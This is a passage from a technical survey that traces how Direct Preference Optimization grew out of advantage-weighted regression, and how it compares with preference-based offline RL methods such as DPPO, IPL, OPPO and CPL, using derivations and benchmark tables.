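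The scores also come from the same reward model that supplied VAR's weights, which gives VAR an advantage. GPT-4o's judgements avoid this problem, and they also favoured VAR. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, VAR had a win rate of 71.1% and DPO 49.4%. Results on general chat benchmarks were mixed, with DPO slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2.0 (a length-controlled win rate of 8.7% to VAR's 8.3%) and VAR ahead on Arena-Hard (10.8% to 8.6%).

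DPO may have done poorly because of its learning rate. Du and colleagues used the same rates for DPO and VAR, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, which are five and ten times Rafailov and colleagues' default. Several results suggest that the DPO runs went wrong. DPO's reward on held-out data tended to fall from early in training, and on a compressed version of Qwen2.5 32B its final score was below the untrained model's. In another experiment, DPO cut Qwen2.5 7B's success rate on programming problems from 64.6% to 33.5%, while VAR raised it to 68.9%. A fair comparison would tune each method separately.

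It is also unclear how closely VAR follows the weighted loss in its derivation. VAR estimates Z(s) by averaging π_ref(a|s) exp(r/β) over all the responses in a small batch, including those written for other prompts. These are extremely improbable under s, so the prompt's own response would normally dominate the average, and that response's reward would then cancel out of its weight. The code presumably rescales the probabilities somehow.

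Du and colleagues' choice of training data points to a practical drawback of scalar weights. They didn't train on the dataset that matched their test prompts because the available reward models often scored the preferred response below the rejected one. DPO can use such data unchanged because it trains on the preference labels directly.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares how training methods change a model's parameters. Reward-weighted likelihood changed them in much the same direction as plain supervised fine-tuning, and the sizes of the changes differed by at most 7%. The paper suggests that if reward weighting does better after the same number of steps, it is probably because it moves the parameters further in that direction, so longer supervised fine-tuning should close the gap. An offline version of GRPO, whose advantages can be negative, changed the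 parameters in a substantially different direction. DPO differed in both its parameter changes and its accuracy, but it was also trained with a learning rate ten times smaller and about a fortieth of the examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its loss.

Together, the experiments support contrastive training when good responses are rare under the reference policy and the labels are more reliable than any available score. Weighted likelihood can match DPO, and may beat it, when the reference policy already produces good responses or a good reward model exists.

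### What was already there

By 2019 the weighted methods had most of the mathematics of DPO: the exponentiated target, the KL constraint from which it is derived, and a supervised loss on recorded data. Peters and Schaal had worked in DPO's one-step setting in 2007. The Bradley–Terry model was much older, and Christiano and colleagues had already combined it with neural networks.

Reward-weighted regression, AWR, AWAC, CRR and IQL all start with a reward or a critic and use the formula to compute weights for a policy. DPO reverses this, which no earlier method in this line of work had done, by starting with a policy and computing the reward for which it would be optimal. The rearrangement takes one line, but it lets the policy network also represent the reward, which is what makes a separate reward model unnecessary.

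The data also had to come in pairs that share a state. Weighted regression trains on one action at a time, so Z(s) stays in each weight unless someone drops it. In DPO it cancels exactly, but only because both responses answer the same prompt. With two different prompts, the difference β log Z(s₁) − β log Z(s₂) would remain. A language model can easily produce a second response to the same prompt, but such pairs are much harder to collect with a robot because it rarely returns to exactly the same state.

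The last requirement for DPO was a reference policy whose probabilities are known, because DPO needs π_ref(a|s) for both responses in every pair. Weighted regression doesn't need the probabilities of μ, which the AWAC paper presented as a major advantage. With a language model, we can compute the reference probabilities by running the frozen model on the text, so a requirement that was a serious obstacle in robotics is easy to meet here.

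Having π_ref in the loss also lets DPO use a reference other than the model that produced the pairs. Weighted regression, by contrast, keeps the trained policy close to whatever policy produced the records. In DPO's summarisation experiment, a model different from the reference but similar to it had written the summaries that people judged. Rafailov and colleagues still recommend a reference close to the source of the data. If the original model is unavailable, they fit a reference by maximum likelihood on the preferred responses, which brings back some of the modelling that AWAC was designed to avoid.

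### From advantage weighting to DPO

Three of DPO's developers, Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, already knew the weighted methods well. They had written *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020) with Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine, who had co-developed AWR. The paper used AWR and fixed recordings of related tasks to train policies that adapt to a new task from a handful of recorded trajectories.

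AWR's loss alone didn't work well for this purpose. Mitchell and colleagues proved that the recorded action and its weight can't both be recovered from the loss's gradient, so an update can lose information about which task the policy faces. They therefore gave the policy network a second output that predicted an action's advantage, and trained both outputs during adaptation. So in 2020 a single network already produced both a policy and an estimate of how good each action was, but through separate outputs, whereas DPO uses the policy's log-ratio as that estimate. No source documents that one design led to the other, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

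The DPO paper's statement of contributions briefly describes how the method originated. Archit Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and later wrote the first analysis connecting DPO with weighted regression and unlikelihood training. In discussions with Mitchell, Rafailov proposed autoregressive reward models, which presumably build up a response's reward token by token, as a language model builds up its log-probability. Rafailov then derived the DPO objective. Weighted regression was thus an explicit starting point of the project, but the statement credits the idea of autoregressive reward models separately.

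For the closed-form target, Rafailov and colleagues cite Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper, the AWR paper, and two papers on language models, by Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Go and colleagues (2023). The first citation fits only loosely, because the 2007 derivation has no KL constraint. Their reference list doesn't include REPS, which does have one, or MPO or AWAC.

### How short the step was

The step to DPO arguably looks short only in hindsight, even though it takes just a few lines from the AWR derivation and the Bradley–Terry formula. Mitchell, Rafailov and Finn had been working with advantage weighting since 2020, and the DPO paper appeared in 2023. Researchers who applied the same target to language models in the meantime also treated Z as a quantity to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues cite the papers by Korbak and Go for the difficulty of estimating Z, which they say makes the formula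 hard to use in practice. Seeing that preferences never require Z meant giving up the idea that the formula's purpose was to turn known rewards into a policy.

The sixteen-year gap between reward-weighted regression and DPO is weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of that time there was little reason to look for a method like DPO. Few researchers had large sets of paired responses, and Ziegler and colleagues didn't fine-tune GPT-2 on human preferences until 2019, so the relevant delay is closer to four years.

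Other groups were also replacing reinforcement learning with simpler losses at about the same time. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues describe three concurrent methods. Two of them, RRHF and PRO, train the policy to rank several responses correctly, but their losses still use scores from a reward model. The third, SLiC-HF, has a pairwise loss that needs no such scores:

max(0, δ − log π_θ(a_w|s) + log π_θ(a_l|s)) − λ log π_θ(a_ref|s)

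Here a_ref is a good response to imitate, δ is the margin by which the preferred response should lead, and λ sets the strength of the imitation.

SLiC-HF suggests that researchers would have developed contrastive training on pairs without the exponentiated target. But its first term contains no reference policy. Suppose the original model gives the preferred response e⁵ times the probability of the other, perhaps because it is much shorter. With δ = 1, the first term is already zero and the label has no effect. If the rejected response is instead e⁵ times as probable, training must close the whole gap and then add the margin. DPO measures both responses against the reference policy, so the pair starts with a gap of zero in either case and every label affects training. DPO took this correction, and a precise statement of its loss's target policy, from the formula behind weighted regression.

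## Preference labels in robot and game control

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but in robot and game control people usually compare two short clips that begin in different states and contain dozens of actions. Until 2023, researchers mostly trained a reward model on these comparisons and then applied reinforcement learning.

### Reward models for recorded robot data

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, asked people to watch a recorded episode and draw a curve showing how close the robot was to finishing its task. One person could label hundreds of frames per minute this way. Annotators agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but each used a different scale, so the reward model learned only the ranking. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame q than at frame t,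 the loss is

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1)

which reaches zero once the model scores q at least 0.1 above t. This is the same type of loss as in SLiC-HF. A second term pushes successful frames above 0.9 and unsuccessful ones below 0.7. The reward model therefore did learn from comparisons, but they came from the curves and involved two moments of one episode, not two behaviours.

The team then used the reward model to score its archive of robot experience, which included recordings made for other tasks. Policies trained on those scores could stack blocks, lift a cloth and plug in a USB key. The team trained them with an algorithm similar to D4PG rather than weighted regression, although several of the researchers, including Ziyu Wang, later developed CRR. Early policies often exploited "delusions", undesired behaviours to which the reward model gave high scores. Annotators then drew curves for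 the episodes containing these behaviours, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy, typically two or three times per task. This correction requires running the robot, so it can't be used in purely offline training.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the two-stage route with CRR in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They trained a reward model to distinguish frames of successful demonstrations from frames of unlabelled recordings, and corrected the loss because some unlabelled episodes also succeed. On a task where a simulated arm had to slide an object, CRR scored 214 with the learned rewards and 312 with the true ones. The better of two behaviour clones scored 181. Giving every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every other frame 0 led to a score of 58.

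Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, compared reward models learned from demonstrations with ones learned from success labels on individual frames. With 181 to 371 demonstrations per task, CRR came close to its performance with true rewards on several tasks. Frame labels required only 16 to 47 annotated episodes. Konyushkova and colleagues also found that CRR tolerated errors in the reward model quite well. One likely reason is that CRR trains its policy only on recorded actions.

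Neither paper used comparisons. The labels came from the simulator's true rewards, so the experiments don't show how CRR performs when human labels are inconsistent.

### Human comparisons and implicit Q-learning

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human comparisons. The usual reward model for clips applies the Bradley–Terry formula to total rewards:

P(clip w preferred to clip l) = σ(Σ_w r(s_t,a_t) − Σ_l r(s_t,a_t))

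where Σ_w and Σ_l run over the steps of the two clips. This assumes that each reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. Kim and colleagues doubted both assumptions, because people react to what happened earlier and remember striking moments. Their transformer network computes each reward from the preceding steps and gives each step a weight that depends on the whole clip. IQL then trains a policy on the learned rewards. The table shows average scores, all with IQL:

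| Tasks | True rewards | Plain reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ant mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.3 |
| Four running tasks | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Four robot-arm tasks | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The plain reward model may have done poorly because of its tuning. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) built their own version, tuned it carefully and trained it on random sections of the clips. Their version averaged 83.7 on the eight running and arm tasks, compared with 79.2 for Preference Transformer and 81.5 for the true rewards.

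Such scores can also overstate the quality of a learned reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which still uses the two-stage route with IQL, points out that rewards have little effect on offline algorithms when the data consist only of expert demonstrations. Its experiments therefore include IQL runs with every reward set to zero, which makes all advantages zero and all weights 1, so IQL becomes behaviour cloning. A learned reward is informative only if it beats the zero-reward score. On one of Kim and colleagues' walker datasets, the true rewards and all three learned ones scored between 107 and 111, so results on that dataset can't be used to distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one.

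### Matching the preferred clip

Four preprints from 2023 described methods that do not use a reward model. The earliest, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* by An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), appeared in January. They argued that it is hard to recover rewards for single steps from judgements of whole clips, but much easier to predict the judgements.

Their method, DPPO, measures the distance d between a policy and a clip. At each step, it takes the expected distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, and then averages over the steps. The loss for one comparison is

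−log σ(λ d(π,l) − d(π,w))

with λ between 0 and 1. Suppose a judge prefers a grip at height 0.6 to one at 0.2 in the same state. With λ = 1, the loss depends only on the difference between the two distances. That difference is 0.4 for every height from 0.6 upwards, so nothing keeps the policy near the preferred grip. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at exactly 0.6.

This loss has the Bradley–Terry form, but it contains no KL constraint and no exponentiated target. The loss scores each clip by how closely the policy imitates it. DPPO also keeps a separate network, a classifier that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer. An and colleagues first trained this classifier on only 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task, then used it to label pairs from a much larger dataset. Unlike a reward model, the classifier assigns no score to individual actions.

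| Tasks | IQL, true rewards | IQL, Preference Transformer | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six running datasets | 82.7 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| Two datasets of a hand turning a pen | 52.6 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Two kitchen datasets | 54.7 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

The hand's actions have 24 dimensions, and An and colleagues suspect that methods with a critic work poorly with so many. In the October 2023 version of the paper, they also fine-tuned a language model in what they call a preliminary experiment. Human evaluators gave DPPO a win rate of 69.7% and PPO 66.7%.

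*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPPO, which compresses each trajectory into a learned vector z instead of learning a reward model. It trains a policy π(a|s,z) to reproduce the trajectory from z. The preference labels are used to learn another vector, z*, that represents what the judge likes, and the finished policy acts with z = z*. Unlike earlier methods that conditioned a policy on a trajectory's return, OPPO needs no rewards. It also has no exponentiated target. According to the paper, OPPO outperformed offline reinforcement learning with either true or learned rewards.

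### A critic fitted to preferences

Inverse preference learning (IPL), the method of Hejna and Sadigh, does use the exponentiated target. It starts from the equation that defines Q and solves it for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

Any critic therefore implies a reward for every step. IPL inserts these implied rewards into the formula for comparing clips and fits Q to the human labels by maximum likelihood. It then updates V and extracts the policy by weighted regression, as in IQL.

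The labels alone don't determine Q. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but at γ = 0.99 it raises every Q-value by 100. IPL therefore penalises large implied rewards. Without this penalty, its score on one hopper dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

On the eight running and arm tasks, IPL averaged 79.2, the same as Preference Transformer but below the 83.7 of Hejna and Sadigh's own reward model with IQL. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points against 8.2, and it needed a fifth fewer parameters. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that training can be less stable than with a fixed reward, because the implied reward and the policy keep changing together.

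The paper's November 2023 version describes DPO as a special case of IPL for single decisions. In that setting, the two methods share a target, apart from IPL's penalty, but they reach it differently. With no next state, the formula above reduces to r(s,a) = Q(s,a), so IPL's critic is a reward model, and its policy still comes from weighted regression. Deriving DPO requires one more substitution, which writes Q in terms of the policy.

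### Judging by advantage

The last of the four methods, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), makes the same substitution for whole clips. It starts from an argument by Knox and colleagues (2022) that people judge a clip by how good its decisions were rather than by how much reward it contains.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points on reaching a goal and nothing before that, with γ = 0.9. One clip shows it walking from five steps away to three, and another shows it walking from three steps away to five. Neither clip contains any reward, so a judge who adds up rewards would be indifferent. But both steps in the first clip are optimal and have zero advantage, while the two steps in the second have advantages of −1.54 and −1.39. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with discounted advantages would prefer the first clip 94% of the time.

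These are optimal advantages, A*(s,a), which compare an action with the best possible behaviour instead of with the data policy. If each action always leads to the same next state, the two kinds of judgement differ only in how they treat the ends of a clip:

Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) = Σ γᵗ A*(s_t,a_t) + V*(s₀) − γᵏ V*(s_k)

where k is the number of steps. The distinction vanishes when both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode, as two complete answers to one prompt do. Rafailov and colleagues therefore didn't need to choose between the two models.

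### Deriving contrastive preference learning

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes that the judge's ideal policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(s_t,a_t) − β log π(a_t|s_t))]

This replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, which amounts to using a uniform reference policy. Within one state, the best policy is then proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/β), by the same Lagrangian argument as for the exponentiated target. Its normalising constant is

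Σ exp(Q*(s,a)/β) = exp(V*(s)/β)

where V* is again the soft value. Dividing by this constant gives

π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β) = exp(A*(s,a)/β)

and therefore

A*(s,a) = β log π*(a|s)

The advantage already has V* subtracted, so no normalising constant remains, and the two clips can start anywhere and pass through different states.

Replacing A* in the judge's formula with β log π_θ gives the loss for one comparison:

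−log σ(β Σ_w γᵗ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − β Σ_l γᵗ log π_θ(a_t|s_t))

A network could also learn A* directly from the labels, but training would have to make exp(A*(s,a)/β) sum to one over the actions in every state. This constraint is intractable to enforce for continuous actions and large networks, but a policy's probabilities satisfy it automatically. Even a poorly trained CPL policy is optimal for some reward, because every policy π is optimal for r = β log π.

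Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers π* from unlimited comparisons if the judges follow the model. The argument is simplest for clips of one step. If π_θ predicts the judges' choice correctly for every pair, then

π_θ(a₁|s₁) / π_θ(a₀|s₀) = π*(a₁|s₁) / π*(a₀|s₀)

Summing over all actions a₁ turns both numerators into 1, so the denominators must be equal too. For longer clips, repeating the sum removes one step at a time.

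With limited data, many policies can minimise the loss. Suppose the labels compare only the first two of three actions, and judges are evenly split. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then have the same loss, 0.69, although the second mostly takes an action that nobody judged. CPL adopts DPPO's fix, which is to multiply the rejected clip's sum by λ. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the losses become 0.88 and 1.43, so training favours the policy that stays with the recorded actions.

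Adding a reference policy to the derivation replaces each log π_θ with a log-ratio. For single decisions from the same state, the result without λ is DPO's loss.

### The order of the preprints

| Method | Preprint | What replaces the reward model | Exponentiated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | January 2023 | Distance between policy and clip, with a classifier for pairs of clips | No |
| IPL | May 2023, before DPO | A critic whose implied rewards fit the labels | Yes, to extract the policy |
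| OPPO | May 2023, before DPO | A learned vector that represents preferred behaviour | No |
| DPO | May 2023 | The policy's log-ratio | Yes |
| CPL | October 2023 | The policy's log-probabilities, summed over a clip | Yes, with a uniform reference |

IPL and OPPO reached the preprint server shortly before DPO in the same month, judging by the server's numbering of papers in order of arrival. DPO was therefore not the first method to learn from preferences without a reward model. But none of the three earlier methods used the policy's own log-probabilities as the reward. DPPO came close, because the log-probability of a Gaussian policy with fixed variance depends only on the squared distance between its mean and the recorded action. However, DPPO had no derivation showing which reward its loss optimised.

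Rafailov and Chelsea Finn worked on both CPL and DPO, so CPL was not an independent discovery of DPO's idea. CPL's statement of contributions credits Rafailov with proposing the link between advantages and likelihoods.

### Results against IQL on learned rewards

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. They used 64-step clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. An SAC agent that had mastered the tasks labeled the clips using its advantage estimates. The main baseline fitted a reward model to the same labels and then ran IQL.

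With 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons, CPL had the highest success rate on five of the six tasks. When the policies used camera images, CPL and the baseline performed about equally with the same number of comparisons. With 2,500 clips and a label for every possible pair, CPL did best on four tasks and tied on one. Learning from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with the baseline. CPL used 2.1 million parameters, and the baseline used 9.6 million.

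The labels followed CPL's model of judgement exactly, which favours CPL. The baseline's reward model assumes that judges add up rewards, so with these labels it learns an estimate of A* and treats it as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that this substitution doesn't change the optimal policy. They tuned every method with 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings for other amounts. More comparisons per clip usually helped CPL but sometimes hurt the baseline, whose reward model no longer fitted the labels well. Retuning it might have reduced the gap.

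Human labels provide a more independent test. Three of the papers on direct methods used the same human judgements, collected by Kim and colleagues, and two of them also ran Preference Transformer again. Averages are over the four datasets:

| Dataset | Preference Transformer, original | As rerun for DPPO | As reported with CPL | IPL | DPPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, an agent's early training | 84.5 | 59.7 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 72.4 |
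| Walker, an agent's early training | 71.3 | 43.3 | 76.6 | 59.9 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, average and expert behaviour | 69.0 | 67.8 | 86.7 | 74.5 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Walker, average and expert behaviour | 110.1 | 109.8 | 110.2 | 108.5 | 108.6 | 109.2 |
| Average | 83.7 | 70.2 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 84.8 |

Preference Transformer's average varies from 70 to 88 depending on who ran it, which is more than the direct methods differ from each other. Whether removing the reward model appears to help therefore depends on which run is the baseline.

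DPPO and CPL have almost the same score on every dataset. In these experiments CPL used DPPO's code and its classifier for labelling pairs, so the main difference was the loss. The theory behind CPL's loss gave no visible gain over the plain distance in DPPO's, although it may matter more on other tasks. Both methods did poorly on the walker's early training data. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels were the cause, because a single person produced them by following rules planned in advance, and such labels may not reflect advantages.

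Both approaches remained in use in 2026. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with IPL, CPL and DPPO, and with five methods that fit a reward model. One of the five, LiRE, estimates rewards from ranked lists instead of separate pairs. It consistently did better than the basic combination of a reward model and IQL, but it was still far behind IQL trained on the true rewards on tasks such as the hopper's early training data and sliding a plate.
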